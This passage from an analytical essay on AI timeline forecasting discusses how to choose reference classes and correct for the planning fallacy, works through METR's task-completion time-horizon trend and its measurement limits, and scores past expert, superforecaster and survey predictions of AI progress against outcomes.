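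Calling one of these comparisons "the outside view" doesn't help. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that people were using the term for reference classes, trend extrapolation, averages of several methods, deference to experts and a general distrust of strange conclusions. Cotra's AGI model appeared on both his list of things people called outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and that the rest relied on the good reputation of reference classes. In one of his examples, a person notices a bias and moves an estimate away from it by an intuitive amount, without looking for biases in the other direction. He allowed that such a correction might be valid, but suggested that the forecaster say more candidly that things generally take longer than people expect and that doubling the time seems good enough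 for now, "but I really should look for data on this."

A critical reviewer of Kokotajlo's post replied that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their own judgments, and that people should keep the term but ask what it means in each case. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms. By those definitions, the record of late construction projects and the record of AI progress both count as outside views, yet they still lead to different conclusions about AGI.

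Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, proposes choosing a reference class by model selection, a set of methods for comparing statistical models. A very broad class has plenty of cases but many irrelevant ones, while a very narrow class has close matches but so few that chance dominates their average. The aim is to find the balance that should predict new cases best. Cheng was writing about evidence in court, where there may be many past outcomes to compare. There are no past AGIs to compare, so the method can't pick a class for AGI directly.

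A forecaster can still make the choice of reference class less arbitrary by selecting past cases for features that cause delay, such as a dependence on every step succeeding, rather than for a general resemblance to AI. It also helps to choose the class before looking up its delay factor, since otherwise it's easy to pick fusion after deciding that AGI is far away. The class can be tested on earlier AI milestones, which have both predicted and actual dates. If applying its delay factor would have made most of those predictions worse, the forecaster needs a good reason to trust it about AGI. If two classes remain plausible, reporting a date for each is more informative than giving a single date that doesn't show how much depends on the choice.

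### Five kinds of AI forecast

Applying the five features to real kinds of forecast gives two fairly clear projects, one fairly clear trend and two mixtures.

| Forecast | What it resembles | Where a correction for the planning fallacy belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | Trend | Nowhere, if the series is long enough |
| The opening of a data centre | Project | On the whole schedule |
| A company's target date | Project | On the whole schedule, if the company believes it |
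| An Automated Coder date | Mixed, mostly trend | On any steps left after the trend reaches its threshold |
| AI doing most paid work | Mixed | On the steps between ability and use |

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and its scores form a series that anyone can extend. Cotra's expectation that AI would master the new agent tests in two to three years was close to a forecast of this kind. It matched the record of MATH, an earlier set of mathematics problems released in January 2021. AI systems were about halfway to mastering MATH by June 2022 and finished roughly a year later. Cotra didn't need to know which company would succeed or how, and the two and a half years MATH took already included time spent on failed attempts. One earlier benchmark is weak support for a forecast. Hers turned out too slow, so adding time for delays would have made it less accurate.

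Opening a data centre is an ordinary construction project. The owner needs permits, a grid connection, transformers, cooling and chips, and one missing item can hold up the rest. Flyvbjerg's method fits well here, because a forecaster can look up how late similar sites were. But past growth in the total computing power available to AI companies already reflects the sites that opened late, so anyone who extends that growth and then adds a delay for each new site is counting the delays twice.

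A company's target date can resemble a project schedule, because the people who set it are usually the people who will do the work, and they have a particular system in mind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" (quoted in the newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, 2025). If OpenAI does know how, it has a list of steps, and its dates should be corrected for the planning fallacy like those of any other plan. A company may also base its target on a trend, in which case only the steps that the trend doesn't cover need correcting.

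**An Automated Coder date.** The AI Futures Project's milestone is a mixture. Much of the forecast rests on the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon doubles at a constant pace, then

wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

Suppose, for illustration, that the present horizon is 10 hours and doubles every four months. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the horizon must grow 200-fold, which takes 7.6 doublings, or 31 months. If it needs ten working years, the wait is 44 months. Underestimating the requirement by a factor of ten therefore adds 13 months, and would add the same 13 months to a ten-year forecast. As long as the doubling time stays constant, a mistake about the threshold adds a fixed amount of time,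 however long the original forecast. That favours Kokotajlo's way of applying Hofstadter's law over Erdil's for this part of the forecast. Any work that remains after the threshold, such as making the system reliable on a company's own code, is planned work and can fall behind schedule.

A trend in AI ability covers only part of what must happen before AI does most paid work. Employers also have to buy the systems, reorganise their work and trust the results, and regulators may have to agree. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil considered perfect digital copies of a productive human, which would have all the necessary abilities from the first day. He still expected a median delay of a few years, and perhaps as long as a decade, before they transformed the economy, because people wouldn't start using them immediately. Kokotajlo thought such a delay more plausible for digital humans than for AGI, which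 developers could more easily extend beyond human ability. A forecaster could estimate the adoption stage from how quickly earlier technologies spread. Those records already include hesitation and failed projects, so an estimate based on them needs no extra correction for the planning fallacy, unlike one made by imagining the adoption steps one by one.

### What if AGI needs inventions that no trend measures?

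The best reply to Kokotajlo is that current trends may not lead to AGI at all. 80,000 Hours set out this case in mid-2025, although it thought AGI could arrive by 2030. On this view, training larger models has mainly helped with work such as software engineering, where tasks are clearly defined and often quick to check. Making an accurate diagnosis is one such task, but guiding a patient through six months of treatment and adapting as their needs change is much messier. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that the current approach is fatally flawed and that progress to AGI requires new ideas, which might take time to find.

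In 2023, Erdil and Cotra focused on a specific gap in AI's abilities, which was transfer, or applying learning to a very different kind of task. Humans, for example, evolved to survive on the savannah but can learn to run a company. Neither expected AI to get much better at this within a few years. One possible test in their dialogue was to train an AI on platform games, adventures and visual novels, then see whether it became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. Erdil said that if an AI passed in 2025, he would probably change his mind substantially and move his timeline closer to Cotra's. Patel complained of a similar gap, and in November 2026 he still held that models lacked basic learning abilities.

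If AGI needs such an invention, part of the forecast is a list of steps that must happen in order. Someone has to find the idea, get it to work in a large model, and then make it reliable. Benchmark scores could keep rising on trend in the meantime, because they wouldn't measure progress on these steps.

The size of the effect depends on how likely it is that AGI needs a missing invention. Suppose the trend will reach its threshold in exactly eight years, and the invention has a 25% chance of being ready by then. If there is a 40% chance that AGI needs it, the chance of AGI within eight years is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. Raising the chance that AGI needs the invention makes later dates more likely, but the median stays at eight years until that chance passes two-thirds.

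That chance should stay below certainty for two reasons. First, AI researchers were also inventing new methods during the years the trend covers, so extending it for eight years already assumes that they will keep doing so. The argument works only if the missing invention is harder than the earlier ones or different in kind. Second, developers might manage without it. Cotra compared the first AI able to replace an engineer at OpenAI to a grizzly bear, which catches salmon by instincts that its ancestors evolved. Training could give an AI similarly specialised instincts for coding, even if it remained poor at learning unfamiliar work. She thought such a system could greatly speed up AI research but might leave awkward gaps elsewhere. A missing invention is therefore a stronger reason to expect a late date for AI doing most paid work than for the Automated Coder.

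The planning fallacy doesn't fit well with a forecast that depends on an invention nobody can yet describe. Such an invention has no schedule, so there is no planned time to multiply by a delay factor. When Erdil put his median after 2060, Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that he was giving the betting odds he would accept, based largely on intuition. Once researchers have a design and a date for finishing it, the usual correction applies to that date.

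## How wrong do technology trend forecasts go, and in which direction?

Extending a trend avoids the usual mistake of planners, but the resulting forecasts can still be wrong for other reasons. Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured the size of these errors in *How predictable is technological progress*. They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each past year, they forecast costs in the following years using only the previous five years of changes, which produced 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead.

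They modelled each technology's cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and nₜ is that year's random surprise. In this model, the effect of a surprise is permanent. After an unusually good year for solar modules, costs keep falling from the new, lower level and don't return to the old trend line. A forecaster therefore starts from today's cost and extends the recent average change.

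If a forecaster uses m years of past changes to forecast τ years ahead, the average squared error should grow in proportion to τ + τ²/m. The τ comes from surprises piling up, and the τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecaster extends it. With five years of data, the sum is 1.2 for one year ahead and 30 for ten years ahead, so the typical error, which is proportional to the square root of the sum, grows fivefold. The real errors grew in about this way, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula implies because good years tended to follow good years and bad years bad ones.

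Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few technologies had records long enough to test this. Their selection of technologies may make trends look slightly more reliable than they were, because they dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record, and a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which those would be. Even so, project plans have a much worse record. For example, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond.

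Forecasts can be unbiased and still miss by a lot. Dividing an error in log cost by the drift gives a rough error in the date. Here is what Farmer and Lafond's estimates imply for two technologies ten years ahead, taking one standard deviation as the typical error:

| | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical error in cost | Equivalent error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 10% | a factor of 2.1 | 7 years |
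| Transistors | 39% | a factor of 3.2 | 2.3 years |

The transistor forecast is worse about the cost but better about the date, because when costs fall quickly, even a large error in cost amounts to a short delay or advance. Speed doesn't guarantee this, since faster-improving technologies also tended to have larger forecast errors. For solar modules, the typical miss of seven years is larger than many of the corrections people propose for the planning fallacy. Because that miss can go in either direction, it is a reason to widen a forecast's range rather than move the forecast later.

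### Experts and intuition are often too slow

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared trend models with expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for their probabilities. They checked forecasts made in various past years for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. The models' medians were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. But the experts and the models both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, so adding time for delays would have made the forecasts worse. In a summary published by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers caution that they studied one period and a group of energy technologies whose costs are correlated. The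 result is therefore weaker evidence than six independent cases would be.

Some of the models extrapolated costs over time, as in Moore's law. Others used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Using both provides only a limited check on a forecast. In a larger set of technologies, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that when one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. An AI forecaster who extrapolates a trend first over time and then over computing power should expect the two forecasts to have similar errors too.

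Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compounding growth, gives people who forecast by intuition another reason to guess too low. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) by showing people a pollution index that rose over successive years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asking what it would be five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. In experiments like this, two-thirds of the participants often gave answers below a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

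Exponential growth bias has the opposite effect to the planning fallacy, because people who underestimate compounding expect AI to reach a given level later than it will. Neither bias should much affect a forecaster who calculates a date from a measured growth rate. But exponential growth bias could still lead the forecaster to choose a later date because the calculated one feels too soon.

### Why a higher requirement adds a fixed delay

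A capability that is now at level C and doubles every d years will be at C × 2^(t/d) after t years. Setting this equal to the required level R and solving for t gives the formula already used for the Automated Coder:

wait = d × log₂(R ÷ C)

Now suppose the requirement is really k times higher. The wait becomes d × log₂(kR ÷ C). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this is the original wait plus

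delay = d × log₂(k)

R has dropped out, which is why the length of the forecast made no difference in the Automated Coder example. If AGI needs a 32-fold improvement and the capability doubles every six months, five doublings take 2.5 years. A requirement four times higher adds two more doublings, or one year. Here is the same mistake in longer forecasts, along with the size of mistake that would double the wait:

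| Doublings needed | Forecast | Wait if the requirement is 4 times higher | Mistake that would double the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 32 times |
| 10 | 5 years | 6 years | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 10 years | 11 years | about 1 million times |

Without such a mistake, doubling the wait means assuming that the growth rate halves today. But even on a steady trend, Erdil's multiplier could be right if people know less about more distant requirements. A forecaster who misjudges a level five doublings away by a factor of 4 might misjudge one twenty doublings away by a factor of 256, and the delay would then grow in proportion to the forecast wait. The derivation also doesn't require k to be larger than 1. If AGI needs only a quarter of the supposed level, it arrives a year early.

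Such a forecast can also fail because the trend changes. If the doubling time in the first example lengthens to a year after three doublings, the last two take two years and the total wait is 3.5 years. Solar power is an example. Farmer and Lafond observed that it could provide 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate. Solar modules kept getting cheaper, but in 2024 solar power supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of its energy. The International Energy Agency scenario they compared this with, in which solar panels generate 16% of electricity in 2050, now looks too slow.

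A trend can also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. If progress stays twice as fast, the remaining wait will be half as long as the earlier trend implied. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

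### Moravec's brain and Cotra's anchors

Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by 2010 failed because he underestimated what it would require. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion calculations per second to match a human brain. Japan's Earth Simulator was already running at about 36 trillion in 2002, but nobody had human-level AI then or in 2010.

Moravec later raised the requirement tenfold, to 100 trillion calculations per second, and in *Robot* (1999) expected robots to match human reasoning by about 2040. With computing power doubling every 18 months, the higher requirement explains only about five of the thirty years added to the forecast. The new date was also for affordable robots developed over four generations, whereas the earlier one was for a single very expensive machine. Computing power turned out to be only part of what AI needed,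 and Moravec's trend couldn't be used to predict how long researchers would take to find good training methods.

Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, used a similar trend but treated the requirement as highly uncertain. It used comparisons with biology, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ calculations while growing to adulthood, and Cotra put the total for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹. The difference is a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings. Even at one doubling a year, choosing the higher anchor over the lower one would add about 56 years, regardless of how long the original forecast was.

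Cotra spread her probability across several anchors and got a median of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because she had decided that AI only needed to be able to automate AI research, which would soon lead to the other abilities. Moravec had set the requirement too low, and Cotra came to think she had set hers too high. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, but they show that correcting the requirement can make a forecast either later or earlier.

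### The trend in METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI forecasting now measures what AI can do rather than how much computing power it uses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The people have about five years of relevant experience on average but no prior knowledge of the particular project. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Each AI then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

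chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the AI's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. It also doesn't mean the AI has an even chance at every task of that length. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

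METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which first published the trend, reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months for six years. According to a review of METR's full paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings.

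The pace then picked up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

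Going from 50-minute tasks to 40-hour, or week-long, tasks takes 5.6 doublings. At the original rate of seven months per doubling, that would have taken 39 months from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until spring 2028. It took about 21 months at most, a delay factor of roughly 0.5. Someone who had doubled the wait to allow for the planning fallacy would have expected week-long tasks in 2031. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the original trend was clearly too slow.

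Some of the apparent acceleration came from changes in measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend line steeper. Independent evidence also shows faster progress, but on similar kinds of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train AI by trial and error.

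Doublings also aren't all equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024, when the best models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, look more impressive than it was. It doesn't explain the faster doubling since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

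### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR can measure an AI's time horizon well only if its tasks include some that the AI usually passes and some that it usually fails. Most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the best models began to fail too few of them. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. A month later, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small decisions in the analysis also started to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

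Adding longer tasks is expensive because somebody has to do them. Timing two professionals on a month-long task takes two months of skilled work and gives one data point. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that even in 2024, many academics were shocked that one set of difficult science questions had cost about a hundred thousand dollars. METR has often used estimates instead, and only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January 2026 set had measured human times. The tasks it added in November are much longer, and their lengths are also estimates.

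*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts and uncertain human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about four months at the current pace. Even the whole range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 hours to 66, amounts to only 13 months. The slope would also be affected if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. They would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who did the easier ones would have, making the long tasks look shorter than they should. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR's estimate.

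A more serious doubt is whether the measured tasks resemble the work AGI would have to do. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

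*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimated the time horizon that METR's trend would imply for the same models at an 80% success rate. This estimate was 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon in Google's. If the horizon for real work also doubles every 3.6 months, closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, which delays a forecast by 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. If it doubled only once a year, the same gap would take five years to close, and later doublings would be slow too.

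Four months is too short to establish a growth rate, and employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. The growth rate for everyday research work is still the most useful number to find out, because an error of a factor of three in it makes the forecast of the remaining wait wrong by the same factor. Errors of this kind do multiply a forecast, as Erdil argues.

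## Have outside forecasters expected AI progress too early or too late?

Outside forecasters have mostly expected AI progress too late. AI achieved its test scores and results in mathematics earlier than they predicted. They have tended to make the opposite error about computer hardware, the number of research papers and public concern about AI. The forecasters include AI researchers, some of them in industry, as well as superforecasters and members of the public, so "outside" is a loose description. They are outsiders in the sense that they were predicting a field's progress rather than scheduling their own work.

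### Early surveys and contests

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked AI experts when machines would reach a long list of milestones. Cotra (2023) writes in *Language models surprised us* that games and robotics then advanced more slowly than the experts had expected, while language and programming advanced faster. For example, they expected AI to be able to write simple Python algorithms, such as a sorting routine, in about 2026, but it could do so in 2021. When Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, the experts thought AI was years away from being able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were doing it within months.

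Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, organised a contest in August 2021 in which professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI scores on several tests. These included MATH, the set of competition problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 7% to about 13% by the end of June 2022, and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best score reached 50%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, but the score reached 68%, also far outside the range they thought plausible.

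Two of the contest's tests involved vision. AI did somewhat better than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat worse than the forecast of 70.4% on adversarial CIFAR-10, a test that uses small pictures slightly altered to fool the AI. This second test measures robustness, or how well a system performs when someone is trying to make it fail.

The jump on MATH came from one paper, about Google's Minerva model, published the day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was still about 7%, so if the paper had come out two days later, the forecasters' 13% would have counted as too optimistic. But their longer forecast, 52% by June 2025, would still have been too pessimistic. Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly high, and Minerva came within two points of it three years early.

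Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, which made some forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. To get a forecast without that limit, Steinhardt paid another group of forecasters, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score. They gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50%.

The second year's results were more mixed. By June 2023, the best scores had risen to 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had published forecasts in July 2022, after seeing the first surprise. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, did a little better than him. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but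 again set their range for MMLU far too low.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

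| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, however. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Progress on both technologies depends on companies building expensive plants, so these questions resemble project schedules more than the AI questions do.

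Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The comparison slightly favors these rules, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

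### A tournament with errors in both directions

Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, commissioned a broader set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 of the 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, Prieto found where the true value fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If a crowd is unbiased, about half the true values should fall above its medians and about a tenth above its 90th percentiles. If too many fall near the top, the crowd expected too little progress.

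Prieto found no evidence of bias across all the questions combined, but separating them by subject showed that errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

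Some of the questions on which the crowd was too optimistic had little to do with AI. One hardware measure covered the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI models. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Even so, the overestimates were large. Results below the crowd's median were more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, although the second range should contain four times as many results.

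### The AI 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents followed AI closely, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The last column shows the actual gain divided by the forecast gain, so a figure above 1 means they underestimated progress.

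| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
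| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of forecasters overestimating progress on a test. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 had already scored 71.7%. From that score, the forecast gain was 16 points and the actual gain was 9. Respondents argued that companies competed over this test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that the scores hadn't ended up closer to 90%.

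The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, partly because some people answered late. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that by the end of 2024, a year early, o3 had scored 24% and passed the median of the forecasts made before its announcement. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. The 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) expected too much. Their median was 65.7%, and even their lower quartile, 52%, was well above the outcome.

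These respondents underestimated revenue the most, although they were more bullish about AI than almost anyone. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure; revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far short of the actual $30.4 billion. Most of the error therefore came from underestimating growth.

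### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In November and December 2025, it asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, four models were tied for the top score with one solved problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is a smaller advance on what AI could already do than the jump in the top score suggests.

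AI progress surprised the panel again in 2026, when its predictions for December roughly matched what an existing model could already do. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May, panelists predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured until then was 1.5 hours, and the median predictions were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released before the survey opened.

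Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes 1.2 doublings. Over a little more than eight months, that is one doubling every seven months, the pace METR had published in early 2025. Newer models had since improved faster than that. The panel's median forecast matched the old trend, though not every panelist extended a trend.

The same survey asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median years of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both medians are conditional on most panelists agreeing that AGI exists before 2100, which the median panelist thought 80% likely. The unconditional median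 is therefore the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so their unconditional median is around 2057.

### Mathematics

Forecasts of when AI would solve famous open problems missed by the most years. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. (These are seven problems for which a foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000.)

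LEAP's experts were less pessimistic a few months later. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the top quarter of experts gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter no more than 30%. Many experts with high forecasts cited a statement from Google DeepMind's chief executive that its team was close to a solution, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed such statements.

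AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median forecast. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a paper on the future of mathematics, lists two of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, among the long-standing questions that people had resolved with substantial help from AI by late November.

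The LEAP forecast is harder to score, since an event with a 60% chance of happening by 2040 might well happen in 2026. But if the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would imply only about a 7% chance by September 2026. An expert could have thought the early years were the most likely, but few who thought so would have put the chance by 2040 as low as 60%.

According to the same review, surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. That bias should have made the forecasts too early, so it can't explain why researchers' forecasts about mathematics were decades too late.

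### Todd's scoring in October 2026

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In Todd's assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it but by less, and only company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic. Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and now thinks the article underestimated the rate of progress.

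Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected slower progress. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that errors in 42% of the problems were corrected in June 2026, so some of the rise may come from better questions. But AI had already passed Todd's 2026 forecast a year early, before the corrections.

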